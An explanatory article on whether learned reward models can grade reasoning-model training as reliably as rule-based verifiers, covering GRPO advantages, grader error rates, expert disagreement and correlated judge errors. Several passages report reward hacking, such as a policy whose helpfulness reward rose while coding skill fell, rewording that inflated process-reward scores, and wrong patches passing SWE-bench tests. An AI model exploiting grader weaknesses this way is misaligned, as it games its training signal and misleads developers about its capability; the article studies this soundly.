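# General reward models as accurate as verifiers: building and testing them for reasoning models

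## Reward models, verifiers and how they steer training

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Developers produce such models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy. A simple program can grade answers to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or code that comes with a set of tests. Most of what people want from language models, such as a legal argument, a research plan or a short story, has no answer key or tests, so the grader has to be a reward model, which is another model that has learned to score answers. A general reward model scores answers to any kind of task. The research goal is to build one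 accurate enough that a policy can train on it as safely as on a program that checks the answer.

### One training step

In this kind of training, the policy receives only a numerical score for each answer it writes, not a reference solution, so the grader's mistakes become part of the training signal.

Many open reasoning models rely on an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used it to train DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and an experimental sibling, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A GRPO step begins with a question. The policy samples a group of G answers to it, the grader gives answer number i a reward r_i, and the algorithm turns each reward into an "advantage":

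A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Subtracting the mean means that an answer counts as good only if its reward is above the average for answers to the same question. Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard questions on a common scale. The update then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, more strongly the larger the advantage. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, the algorithm clips the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one, so that moving the probability past a set limit doesn't improve the objective further. It also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the policy. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) needs a separate value model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group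 mean instead.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Suppose a group has four answers, of which A and D are correct and B and C are wrong. A faultless grader scores them 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation of these scores are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. The table also shows the result when the grader makes one mistake.

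| Answer | Advantage, no mistake (1, 0, 0, 1) | Advantage, B wrongly accepted (1, 1, 0, 1) | Advantage, D wrongly rejected (1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | +1 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| B (wrong) | −1 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| C (wrong) | −1 | −1.73 | −0.58 |
| D (correct) | +1 | +0.58 | −0.58 |

One wrong score changes all four advantages. If the grader accepts the incorrect answer B, training makes B more likely, reinforces the correct answers about two fifths less, and penalizes C more heavily. If the grader rejects the correct answer D, training penalizes D and reinforces A more strongly, because A is now the only answer marked correct.

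Accepting a wrong answer does the most harm on hard questions. If GRPO samples four answers per question and the policy solves a question one time in ten, all four answers will be wrong in about two groups out of three. A perfect grader gives those four answers equal rewards, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the grader accepts one of them, that answer receives an advantage of +1.73 and the others receive −0.58, so the policy learns only the mistake. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in such graders, that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts".

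A grader's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. Youden's index combines the two as 1 minus their sum. Both rates depend on what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning as well as the right final answer, accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. GRPO with a single score per answer cannot distinguish valid reasoning from flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer, because it applies the same advantage to the whole answer, including the bad steps.

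### Kinds of grader

A rule-based verifier is a program that checks an answer by fixed rules. For mathematics, it extracts the final answer, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with a reference answer that the developers take to be correct. For code, it runs the submitted program against tests. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if it establishes the formal statement. Training on rewards from such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Fixed rules take little compute to apply, and the eloquence of a response doesn't affect the result, but they can make mistakes. For example, a checker that compares strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different even though they are equal.

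A model-based verifier is a language model that reads the policy's answer and the reference answer and decides whether they agree, so differences in wording or notation matter less. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) uses the term only for models fine-tuned for this task, while Gupta and Joshi also include ordinary language models prompted without such fine-tuning. Under both definitions, the verifier needs a reference answer.

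A judge is a language model prompted to grade answers. It may also have been trained to grade, depending on the study. A reward model, in the usual sense, has been trained to grade, and often takes only the question and the answer as input.

Researchers use the terms "reward model" and "verifier" loosely, so the information a grader receives is a better guide to its likely errors than its name. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that people often call reward models verifiers. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) does the reverse. Its training system uses exact matching for problems with one definite answer and runs code in a sandbox. For free-form answers in mathematics, logic and science, it uses what the paper calls reward models, but these predict whether an answer means the same as a reference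 solution, which makes them model-based verifiers. The system uses a reward model that learned from preferences and works without a reference only for search tasks.

### How a reward model arrives at a score

The classical design produces a bare number. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt x, and a person or another model marks one as chosen (y_c) and the other as rejected (y_r). The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, then ties the probability of that choice to the difference between two scores:

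P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model r to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) over all pairs. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives this loss for this design. Equal scores correspond to a 50% chance that the chosen answer wins, and a lead of 2 corresponds to 88%. The loss is about seventeen times as large when the rejected answer leads by 2 as when the chosen answer does, so training concentrates on pairs the model ranks wrongly.

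The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged. The scores therefore have no built-in threshold above which an answer is correct. They can rank two wrong answers but can't show that both are wrong. The missing zero point doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group mean anyway, but dividing by the standard deviation causes trouble. Scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01 yield the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1. If all four answers are wrong, a rule-based verifier would return four zeros and the policy would not be updated. A scalar reward model almost never returns an exact tie, so even its smallest score differences produce full-sized updates.

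A reward model can also be trained as a classifier on answers labeled "correct" or "incorrect". Its output, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that an answer is right, so a threshold sets the minimum estimated probability for accepting an answer. With a label for each step of a solution, developers can train a process reward model, which scores each step, whereas an outcome reward model gives one score to the complete answer. Step labels are scarce. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that process reward models were better than outcome reward models at choosing among finished solutions but no better as a reward for reinforcement learning.

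In a newer design, the grader writes a criticism of an answer before scoring it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, distinguish scalar models, which output a number directly, from generative models, which write a criticism from which a program extracts a score, by default a whole number from 1 to 10. Some hybrids do both. Writing lets the grader work through the problem. A developer can also sample several different criticisms of one answer from a generative model and add up the scores, whereas a scalar model returns the same number every time. The researchers took the generative approach with their own reward model, DeepSeek-GRM. This approach takes more computing time because the model must write a criticism of every answer in every group.

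Graders also differ in how many answers they evaluate at once. A pointwise model scores each answer separately. A pairwise model picks the better of two answers, so turning its choices into rewards for a group of sixteen takes many comparisons or some additional method. A Bradley-Terry model is pointwise even though it trains on pairs, because once trained it scores answers one at a time.

Any of these designs can work with or without a reference answer in the prompt. A grader that has the reference must recognise whether the answer means the same thing, rather than know or work out whether it is right. Some methods still require a reference but drop the separate grader model. They use the probability that the language model assigns to the reference answer as the reward.

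### From learned rewards to checkable ones

Reward models were used to train language models before verifiers were. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, people compared answers, a scalar reward model learned from their comparisons, and the policy was trained on the model's scores. The goal was helpful and acceptable conversation, which no program could score.

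*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models after their initial pretraining, introduced the term RLVR. It kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 training prompts were school and competition mathematics problems, plus instructions whose constraints a program can check. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. Adding a reward model's scores to the verified reward, also on GSM8K, gave noisier and generally worse results. That test is narrow, because a reward model can add little besides errors when the checker is already close to perfect.

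DeepSeek-R1 turned this choice into a widely followed pattern. Guo and colleagues rewarded R1-Zero equally for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. They chose not to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether to score whole answers or single steps, explaining that they had observed that such models "are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale RL". Reward hacking is a rise in the measured reward without any improvement at the task. Guo and colleagues added that retraining a reward model takes substantial computing resources and complicates training.

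The ban did not cover general prompts, for which DeepSeek-R1 trained on two learned reward models. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, compared each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear margin and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe. The developers used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. Even so, most of that stage's improvement came in conversation and instruction-following. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6.

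The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* documents reward hacking in a training run where the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. This is good evidence that training against a reward model can make a policy worse, but weaker evidence against reward models for reasoning in general, because the helpfulness model was trained only on non-reasoning questions and not to recognise working programs. Guo and colleagues leave the question open and hope that a "robust reward model" will one day cover tasks, such as writing, for which they could find no reliable signal.

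Since then, according to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), most efforts to improve models at mathematics and logic have come to rely on rewards from rules or verifiers, and most of that work both trains and tests within checkable domains. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, offered a general reason in 2025 for expecting progress to come there first. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

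- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at the same time;
- the result of the check tracks the real quality closely;
- solutions to one problem can be ranked by degree of goodness, not merely passed or failed.

Wei cites as evidence that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. This is partly a selection effect, as he partly concedes, because a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular. He also uses "proportional" figuratively, without measuring the relationship. The underlying argument doesn't depend on the benchmark record or on strict proportionality, because a policy can take many useful training steps only if it gets many fast and accurate scores.

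For reward modeling, the more useful point in Wei's essay is that preparation can make a task easier to verify. Reading code to see whether it works is tedious, but with good tests, checking takes moments. An answer key does the same for a competition problem. Someone has to prepare the tests or answers once for each task, and a general reward model is an attempt to make checking easy without that preparation. Such a model readily meets Wei's conditions on speed and on checking in bulk. It is harder to make its scores track real quality closely enough, and for some tasks people disagree about what quality is.

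### What "general" and "comparable to a verifier" can mean

Liu, Wang and colleagues require a generalist reward model to accept different kinds of input (one answer, two or many) and to score accurately across domains. A developer can cover several domains without one by sending each task to its own grader, as the search-agent system described above does, but this works only for types of task that already have a grader. A general reward model would also have to handle other types.

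"Comparable to a verifier" is ambiguous. It can mean that the reward model is as accurate as the verifier, making no more errors on a fixed set of answers with trusted labels. It can also mean that a policy trained on the reward model ends up as capable as one trained on the verifier, by a measure that neither grader supplied. Accuracy is easy to test, but comparing training results requires at least one full training run per grader.

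An experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues at Meta shows how far the two can diverge. They trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with each of three graders, all of which had reference answers. The graders were math-verify, a common rule-based library; general-verifier, a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters; and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger general-purpose model acting as a judge. They measured the graders' accuracy against human labels on 168 answers where math-verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed. They ran the training on two sets of problems. Their own Principia Collection has answers such as matrices, equations and piecewise functions, while DeepScaleR has competition problems with mostly numerical answers.

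| Grader | Agreement with human labels | Average benchmark score after training on Principia | Average benchmark score after training on DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 13.31 | 13.31 |
| math-verify | 5.95% | 16.30 | 28.67 |
| general-verifier | 82.74% | 9.54 | 29.93 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.24% | 31.80 | 30.45 |

On Principia, training with the grader that agreed with people on 83% of the disputed answers left the policy worse than before, while training with math-verify, which agreed on 6%, improved it slightly. This mismatch is partly due to how the test set was built. It contains only answers on which math-verify and o3 disagree, and o3 is usually right, so the 6% doesn't measure how accurate math-verify is on ordinary answers. This selection effect is itself a reason for caution about claims of equal accuracy, because any accuracy figure depends on how the answers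 were chosen.

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can seriously damage training. But a grader that missed 17% of the cases seems more than slightly imperfect, and the result for math-verify suggests that the amount of error does not fully explain the damage. The direction of the errors may matter more. General-verifier accepted 93% of the right answers, but only 83% of the answers it accepted were right, so it accepted wrong answers more often than it rejected right ones. That fits the arithmetic of the hard questions above, although the experiment did not isolate the cause. On DeepScaleR, the three graders finished within two points of one another. A claim that a reward model matches a verifier should therefore specify the problems on which it does so.

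Other studies have also found that a more accurate judge does not always train a better policy. Gupta and Joshi report that one model-based verifier classified answers far more accurately than math-verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. They also report that a checklist-based judge scored below specialized reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies. Such gaps can be expected because the policy's answers change during training while the test set stays the same. Training also reinforces whatever scores well, so a scoring error too rare to affect measured accuracy can become common once the policy learns to trigger it.

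For anyone who intends to train on a reward model, the stricter meaning of "as accurate as a verifier" is the one that matters, namely that training on either gives equal results. This is hard to establish for the tasks that motivate the research, such as writing an essay or a research plan, because they have no verifier-trained policy to compare against. Researchers can instead take checkable tasks, hide the answer key from the reward model, and train on its scores. They then use the key as the oracle, a more trusted measure kept out of training. A good result is evidence about tasks without a key only to the extent that the reward model makes similar errors on both kinds of task.

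## Why answers without a key are hard to grade

Hiding the answer key from a reward model reproduces only some of the difficulties of grading a task that has no key. In both cases, the model has to work out for itself whether an answer is right, and it can mistake fluent writing for sound reasoning. But a task with a hidden key still has a correct answer that everyone accepts, which an essay or a research plan lacks.

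### Competent people disagree

The criteria for a good answer depend on the task. Leaving out most of the details is right in a summary but wrong in a safety analysis. Even people who accept the same criteria may weigh them differently. Researchers train and test reward models on people's judgements, so disagreement makes both the training data and the test less reliable.

The labelers who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Experts judging specialized work can agree much less. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before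 the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, the figure was 68% for judgements that researchers reported making with strong confidence, though this is based on only 65 comparisons.

In the recorded discussions, 37% of the researchers' disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing, interpreted the question differently or didn't know of earlier work. More care or a clearer text might have helped with these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalize. Doing the research might settle those, but only long after the grader has to give a score. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which no experiment can settle. The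 remaining 19% had other causes.

Disagreement also limits how accurate a grader can appear on a test. Suppose one answer in each pair is better and each person independently picks it with probability q. Two people then agree with probability a = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. A perfect grader always picks the better answer, so it matches one person's label with probability q.

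| Agreement between two people | Expected score of a perfect grader | Rise in score when true accuracy rises by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 2.4 points |
| 68% | 80% | 6.0 points |
| 73% | 84% | 6.8 points |

A perfect grader can therefore score above the human agreement rate, but well below 100%. At 53% agreement, the test can hardly distinguish a good grader from a mediocre one. The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard and that people err independently. If people share a bias, they agree more often, and a grader with the same bias scores higher. Collecting more labels per pair averages out careless mistakes, but when people split 55 to 45 because their values differ, asking more people only measures the split more precisely.

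### The grader has to solve part of the problem

Without a reference answer, a grader's accuracy depends on how hard the problem is and which model wrote the answer. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) measured both effects with fifteen language models on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model attempted the problems and judged solutions from all fifteen. When judging, the models wrote out their reasoning and ended with "correct" or "incorrect", without seeing the answer key.

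The judges rejected many correct solutions to hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the study's false negative rate was 49.0% in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a judge that got the wrong answer would mark a correct solution wrong. Zhou and colleagues found this mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, so it is a major cause but doesn't explain most of them.

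Wrong solutions became harder to catch as the model that wrote them improved. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if the judge accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its Youden's index on that model's solutions would be at most 0.17. The comparison covered only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so harder problems alone don't explain the drop. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. In the wrong solutions they examined from strong models, an early mistake, such as a missed case, carried through an otherwise consistent argument.

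A policy also improves during training, so a fixed grader may become less accurate as training succeeds. This is an inference from Zhou and colleagues' results, since they compared finished models. They also found that a better judge did not always help. On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose nearly linearly with the judge's ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, it leveled off at about 65%, where guessing gives 50%. When strong models wrote the solutions, GPT-4o was little more useful as a judge than Qwen2.5-7B. These models are now old, and current judges would catch many of the same errors, but they also have to grade stronger policies. The pattern held for reasoning models, although longer reasoning did help the judges.

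### Graders learn cues that accompany quality

A reward model's training loss favors any feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones. If people chose the longer answer in 60% of the training pairs, length alone would predict their choice better than chance, and the model would probably rely on it most where the content is hardest to assess. DeepSeek-R1's developers balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, which removes that cue but leaves others, such as tidy formatting or a confident tone. Under GRPO, these cues matter most when the answers in a group are equally good, because they then account for all the differences in score.

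Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained a policy with GRPO against a process reward model, then rephrased the policy's answers. The rephrasing eliminated 43% of the gain in reward. If it left the reasoning intact, that part of the gain came from wording.

A judge can also favor answers that resemble its own writing. This would distort training, because the policy may be closely related to the judge. Epoch AI tests models on work its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standards it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a report on a later round, Hong (2026) found that none of six recent models met those standards.

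### Several judges can share one mistake

Developers often ask several judges and take the majority vote to try to cancel out individual quirks. If each judge is right more often than not and they err independently, the majority of a large panel is almost always right. Extra judges help much less if they make the same mistakes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much less, using nine models from seven developers. For each of the 1,000 items in the main test, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli took their majority label as correct.

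The calculation starts by coding each judge's verdict on each item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. For every pair of judges, the correlation between these two columns of numbers shows how far their errors coincide. The average over all 36 pairs is φ. Suppose that every judge's errors have the same variance s² and every pair has correlation φ. The average error of k judges then has variance (s² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ), while the average of n independent judges has variance s² / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

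n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli found φ = 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more similar judges would raise this number only toward a limit of 1/φ, about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error rates but voted independently, the panel was right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if they had voted independently. When the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

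A panel is still useful to someone who doesn't know which judge is best, because the nine judges averaged about 67.5% individually and asking them all gains roughly 4.5 points over that. But choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors independent. The average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different companies, against about 0.44 within a model family, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or using a standard statistical method to estimate which judges were reliable, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

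Some of the shared "errors" may occur because the judges read ambiguous sentences in the same way as each other but differently from the crowd. For instance, they chose "contradiction" too often. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. A larger limitation is that Kohli's judges classified sentences or chose between two answers, so the correlation may differ when judges grade long free-form work. If it is similar, averaging several reward models will reduce random noise in the reward but leave the shared biases, which a policy can learn to exploit.

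### Models as judges of research proposals

The TASTE benchmark illustrates several of these difficulties. Models had to predict which of two proposals a researcher preferred. To get labels worth testing against, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which the same researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

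Baig and colleagues estimated how well another expert would do by drawing a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the one who set the label. The higher-scoring proposal matched the label 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals. These figures apply to pairs that one expert found easy to separate. By the earlier arithmetic, a perfect grader could score about 87% if experts agree 77% of the time, so a model could score higher than the estimate for people.

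The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The other models scored within the range expected from guessing, which is about 40% to 60% for 92 pairs. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though it was among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark has too few pairs to rank the models reliably.

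Two biases explain part of the models' difficulty. Swapping the order of the proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, were told not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same test conditions, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals came from the same question. A score that far below chance would suggest that the model consistently preferred the wrong feature rather than making random errors. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' scores on these 18 pairs by 17 points, though that is a difference of about three pairs.

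Giving the models examples of the researchers' judgements helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the experts nor Fable 5 had a fair chance, because the experts spent about ten minutes per proposal and the model used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The study's schedule supports the first point, since researchers had 90 minutes to read fifteen proposals and another hour to discuss them. The benchmark therefore measures quick expert opinion, and both the people and the models might do better with more time. The existing labels would still be no better for training a reward model, and more careful ones would cost far more to collect.

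### When checking is easier than producing

The usual reply is that judging an answer takes less skill than producing one, so a grader could be reliable even on tasks it couldn't do itself. Wei's "verifier's law" starts from the same asymmetry, which is large for some problems. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes a search, whereas checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

Factoring is easy to check because the answer contains its own evidence. Other answers need additional evidence. A proposed solution to an optimization problem doesn't show that no better one exists, but Zhou and colleagues point out that a second object, called a dual certificate, can prove this for convex problems, a well-behaved class. Similarly, a formal proof provides the evidence for a theorem. A developer can therefore make some tasks easier to grade by requiring the policy to submit evidence with its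 answer, if there is a short, reliable way to check that evidence.

A research proposal has no such certificate. Its value depends on how the experiments turn out and on what the field needs, and a reader has to predict both. Current models may even find producing research easier than judging proposals when they get feedback from experiments. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate coding agent ran them. The best human expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much experimental computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). On TASTE, its predecessor Opus 5 scored near chance. The two tests used different models and different tasks, so their results don't directly compare producing research with judging it. A model in TasteVal also sees the results of each experiment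 before choosing the next, while a judge of proposals sees no results.

Zhou and colleagues' results also count against the idea that checking is a separate and easier skill. Averaged over all problems, a model's accuracy as a judge rose almost in step with its ability to solve them, as one would expect if judging without a key mostly means solving the problem again.

A single step is easier to assess than a whole argument, but small error rates accumulate when a grader checks every step. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps, independently, and fails a solution at the first rejected step, a flawless 50-step solution passes only 36% of the time. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared step-by-step scoring with scoring of whole solutions across 14 subjects, from law to physics. The most consistent gains came from a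 model that wrote a critique and then gave one verdict on the whole solution. Step-by-step scoring was hurt by unreliable step labels from another language model, and it penalized long solutions that included a mistake and its correction.

An imperfect judge can still improve the answers users receive. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o filter Gemma2-9B's and Gemma2-27B's solutions to fairly easy mathematics problems, which cut the smaller model's deficit relative to the larger one from 10.3 points to 2.5. But the judge was stronger than the model it was judging. When the solutions came from the strongest models, filtering added at most about 10 points at any level of difficulty. A developer training the best available policy is in this second situation, because there is no stronger model to use as the judge.

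## Measuring verifiers and reward models on one scale

To decide whether a reward model is good enough to train on, a developer can compare its accuracy with that of the rule-based verifiers already used to train reasoning models. But studies usually report verifier accuracy and reward model scores in different units, and verifiers make more mistakes than people often assume.

### How accurate rule-based verifiers are

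In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used mathematics verifiers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four training sets, collected answers from language models, and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the reference to produce trusted labels. As a check, two people labeled 1,000 answers and agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.93).

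The table gives results for answers by one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, so it equals 1 minus the false negative rate (FNR).

| Verifier | Precision, mathematics | Recall, mathematics (range over four sets) | Precision, general science | Recall, general science |
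|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 1.00 | 0.86 (0.78–0.92) | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.92 (0.86–0.95) | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face math-verify | 0.99–1.00 | 0.93 (0.88–0.95) | 0.98 | 0.47 |

An answer that passes one of these verifiers is almost certainly right. The verifiers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, such as 45° when the reference is π/4. In general science, where answers take more varied forms, they reject about half of the correct ones. Huang and colleagues also found lower recall on answers from stronger models, which solve harder questions whose answers are more difficult to match by rule.

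Recall also depends on how the developer sets up the verifier. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a period at the end, and gave each original and its rewrite to four checkers. Every rewrite is still correct, so each rejection is an error and no labeling is needed. The checkers accepted 95.2%, 87.3%, 79.9% and 53.8% of the rewrites. The two lowest figures come from two settings of the same library, math-verify, which by default reads answers in the typesetting language LaTeX but can also read plain expressions. The two settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures under the default setting.

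These percentages show that naming a library isn't enough to identify a grader. They aren't false negative rates for training, because a policy doesn't produce such rewrites in the same proportions.

Xin also found that one checker accepts some wrong answers because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. Its average false positive rate (FPR) on off-by-one answers, 16%, does not show this threshold.

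Unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong answers, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested case. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software bugs, each with tests for the fix. Gupta and Joshi report that on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, a persistent attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. This is the share of tasks with a loophole the attacker could find, so the false positive rate on ordinary attempts may be much lower. It is still relevant to training because a policy also makes many attempts.

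### Youden's index and the pass rate

If accepted answers get a reward of 1 and rejected answers get 0, Youden's index, J = 1 − FPR − FNR, is the average reward for correct answers minus the average reward for wrong ones. When both error rates are 10%, these averages are 0.9 and 0.1, so J is 0.8. A grader that accepts answers at random has a J of 0, whatever share it accepts, and a grader with a negative J rewards wrong answers more than correct ones on average.

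A useless grader can have high accuracy. If the policy answers a question correctly 5% of the time, a grader that rejects everything is 95% accurate, but its J is 0. *OSReward* (2026) tests models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. It avoids this problem by reporting the share of successes accepted, the share of failures caught, and the mean of the two, called balanced accuracy. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

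J does not depend on the pass rate, the share of the policy's answers that are correct. Precision does. If p is the pass rate, then

precision = p(1 − FNR) / (p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR)

If a grader with both error rates at 10% checks 1,000 answers to questions with a 5% pass rate, it accepts 45 of the 50 correct answers and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 32% of the 140 answers it rewards are correct. The table compares this grader with another that has the same J but makes fewer false positives and more false negatives.

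| Pass rate | Precision with FPR 10%, FNR 10% | Precision with FPR 1%, FNR 19% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% |
| 20% | 69% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 80% | 97% | 99.7% |

Both graders look good on questions the policy usually solves, but on hard questions, most of the answers the first grader rewards are wrong. Anyone who reports J should therefore also report the two error rates.

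The same arithmetic applies to the precision of rule-based verifiers. A precision of 0.99 with a recall of 0.90 implies a false positive rate of 0.9% if half of the tested answers were correct (a 50% pass rate), but 3.6% if 80% were. At a 50% pass rate, J is 0.90 − 0.009, or about 0.89, which is a reasonable target for a reward model in mathematics. In general science, math-verify's J would be only about 0.46 at the same pass rate, so a much less accurate reward model could match it.

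### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks for reward models test whether the model ranks answers correctly. RewardBench pairs a preferred answer with an inferior one for each prompt, and the reward model succeeds if it scores the preferred answer higher. RM-Bench uses the same format but makes the choice harder. As *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes it, the benchmark's designers put an error into one answer and polish the style of the other, so a model that rewards style will choose badly. JudgeBench has 620 pairs and, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), emphasizes factual and logical correctness over preference.

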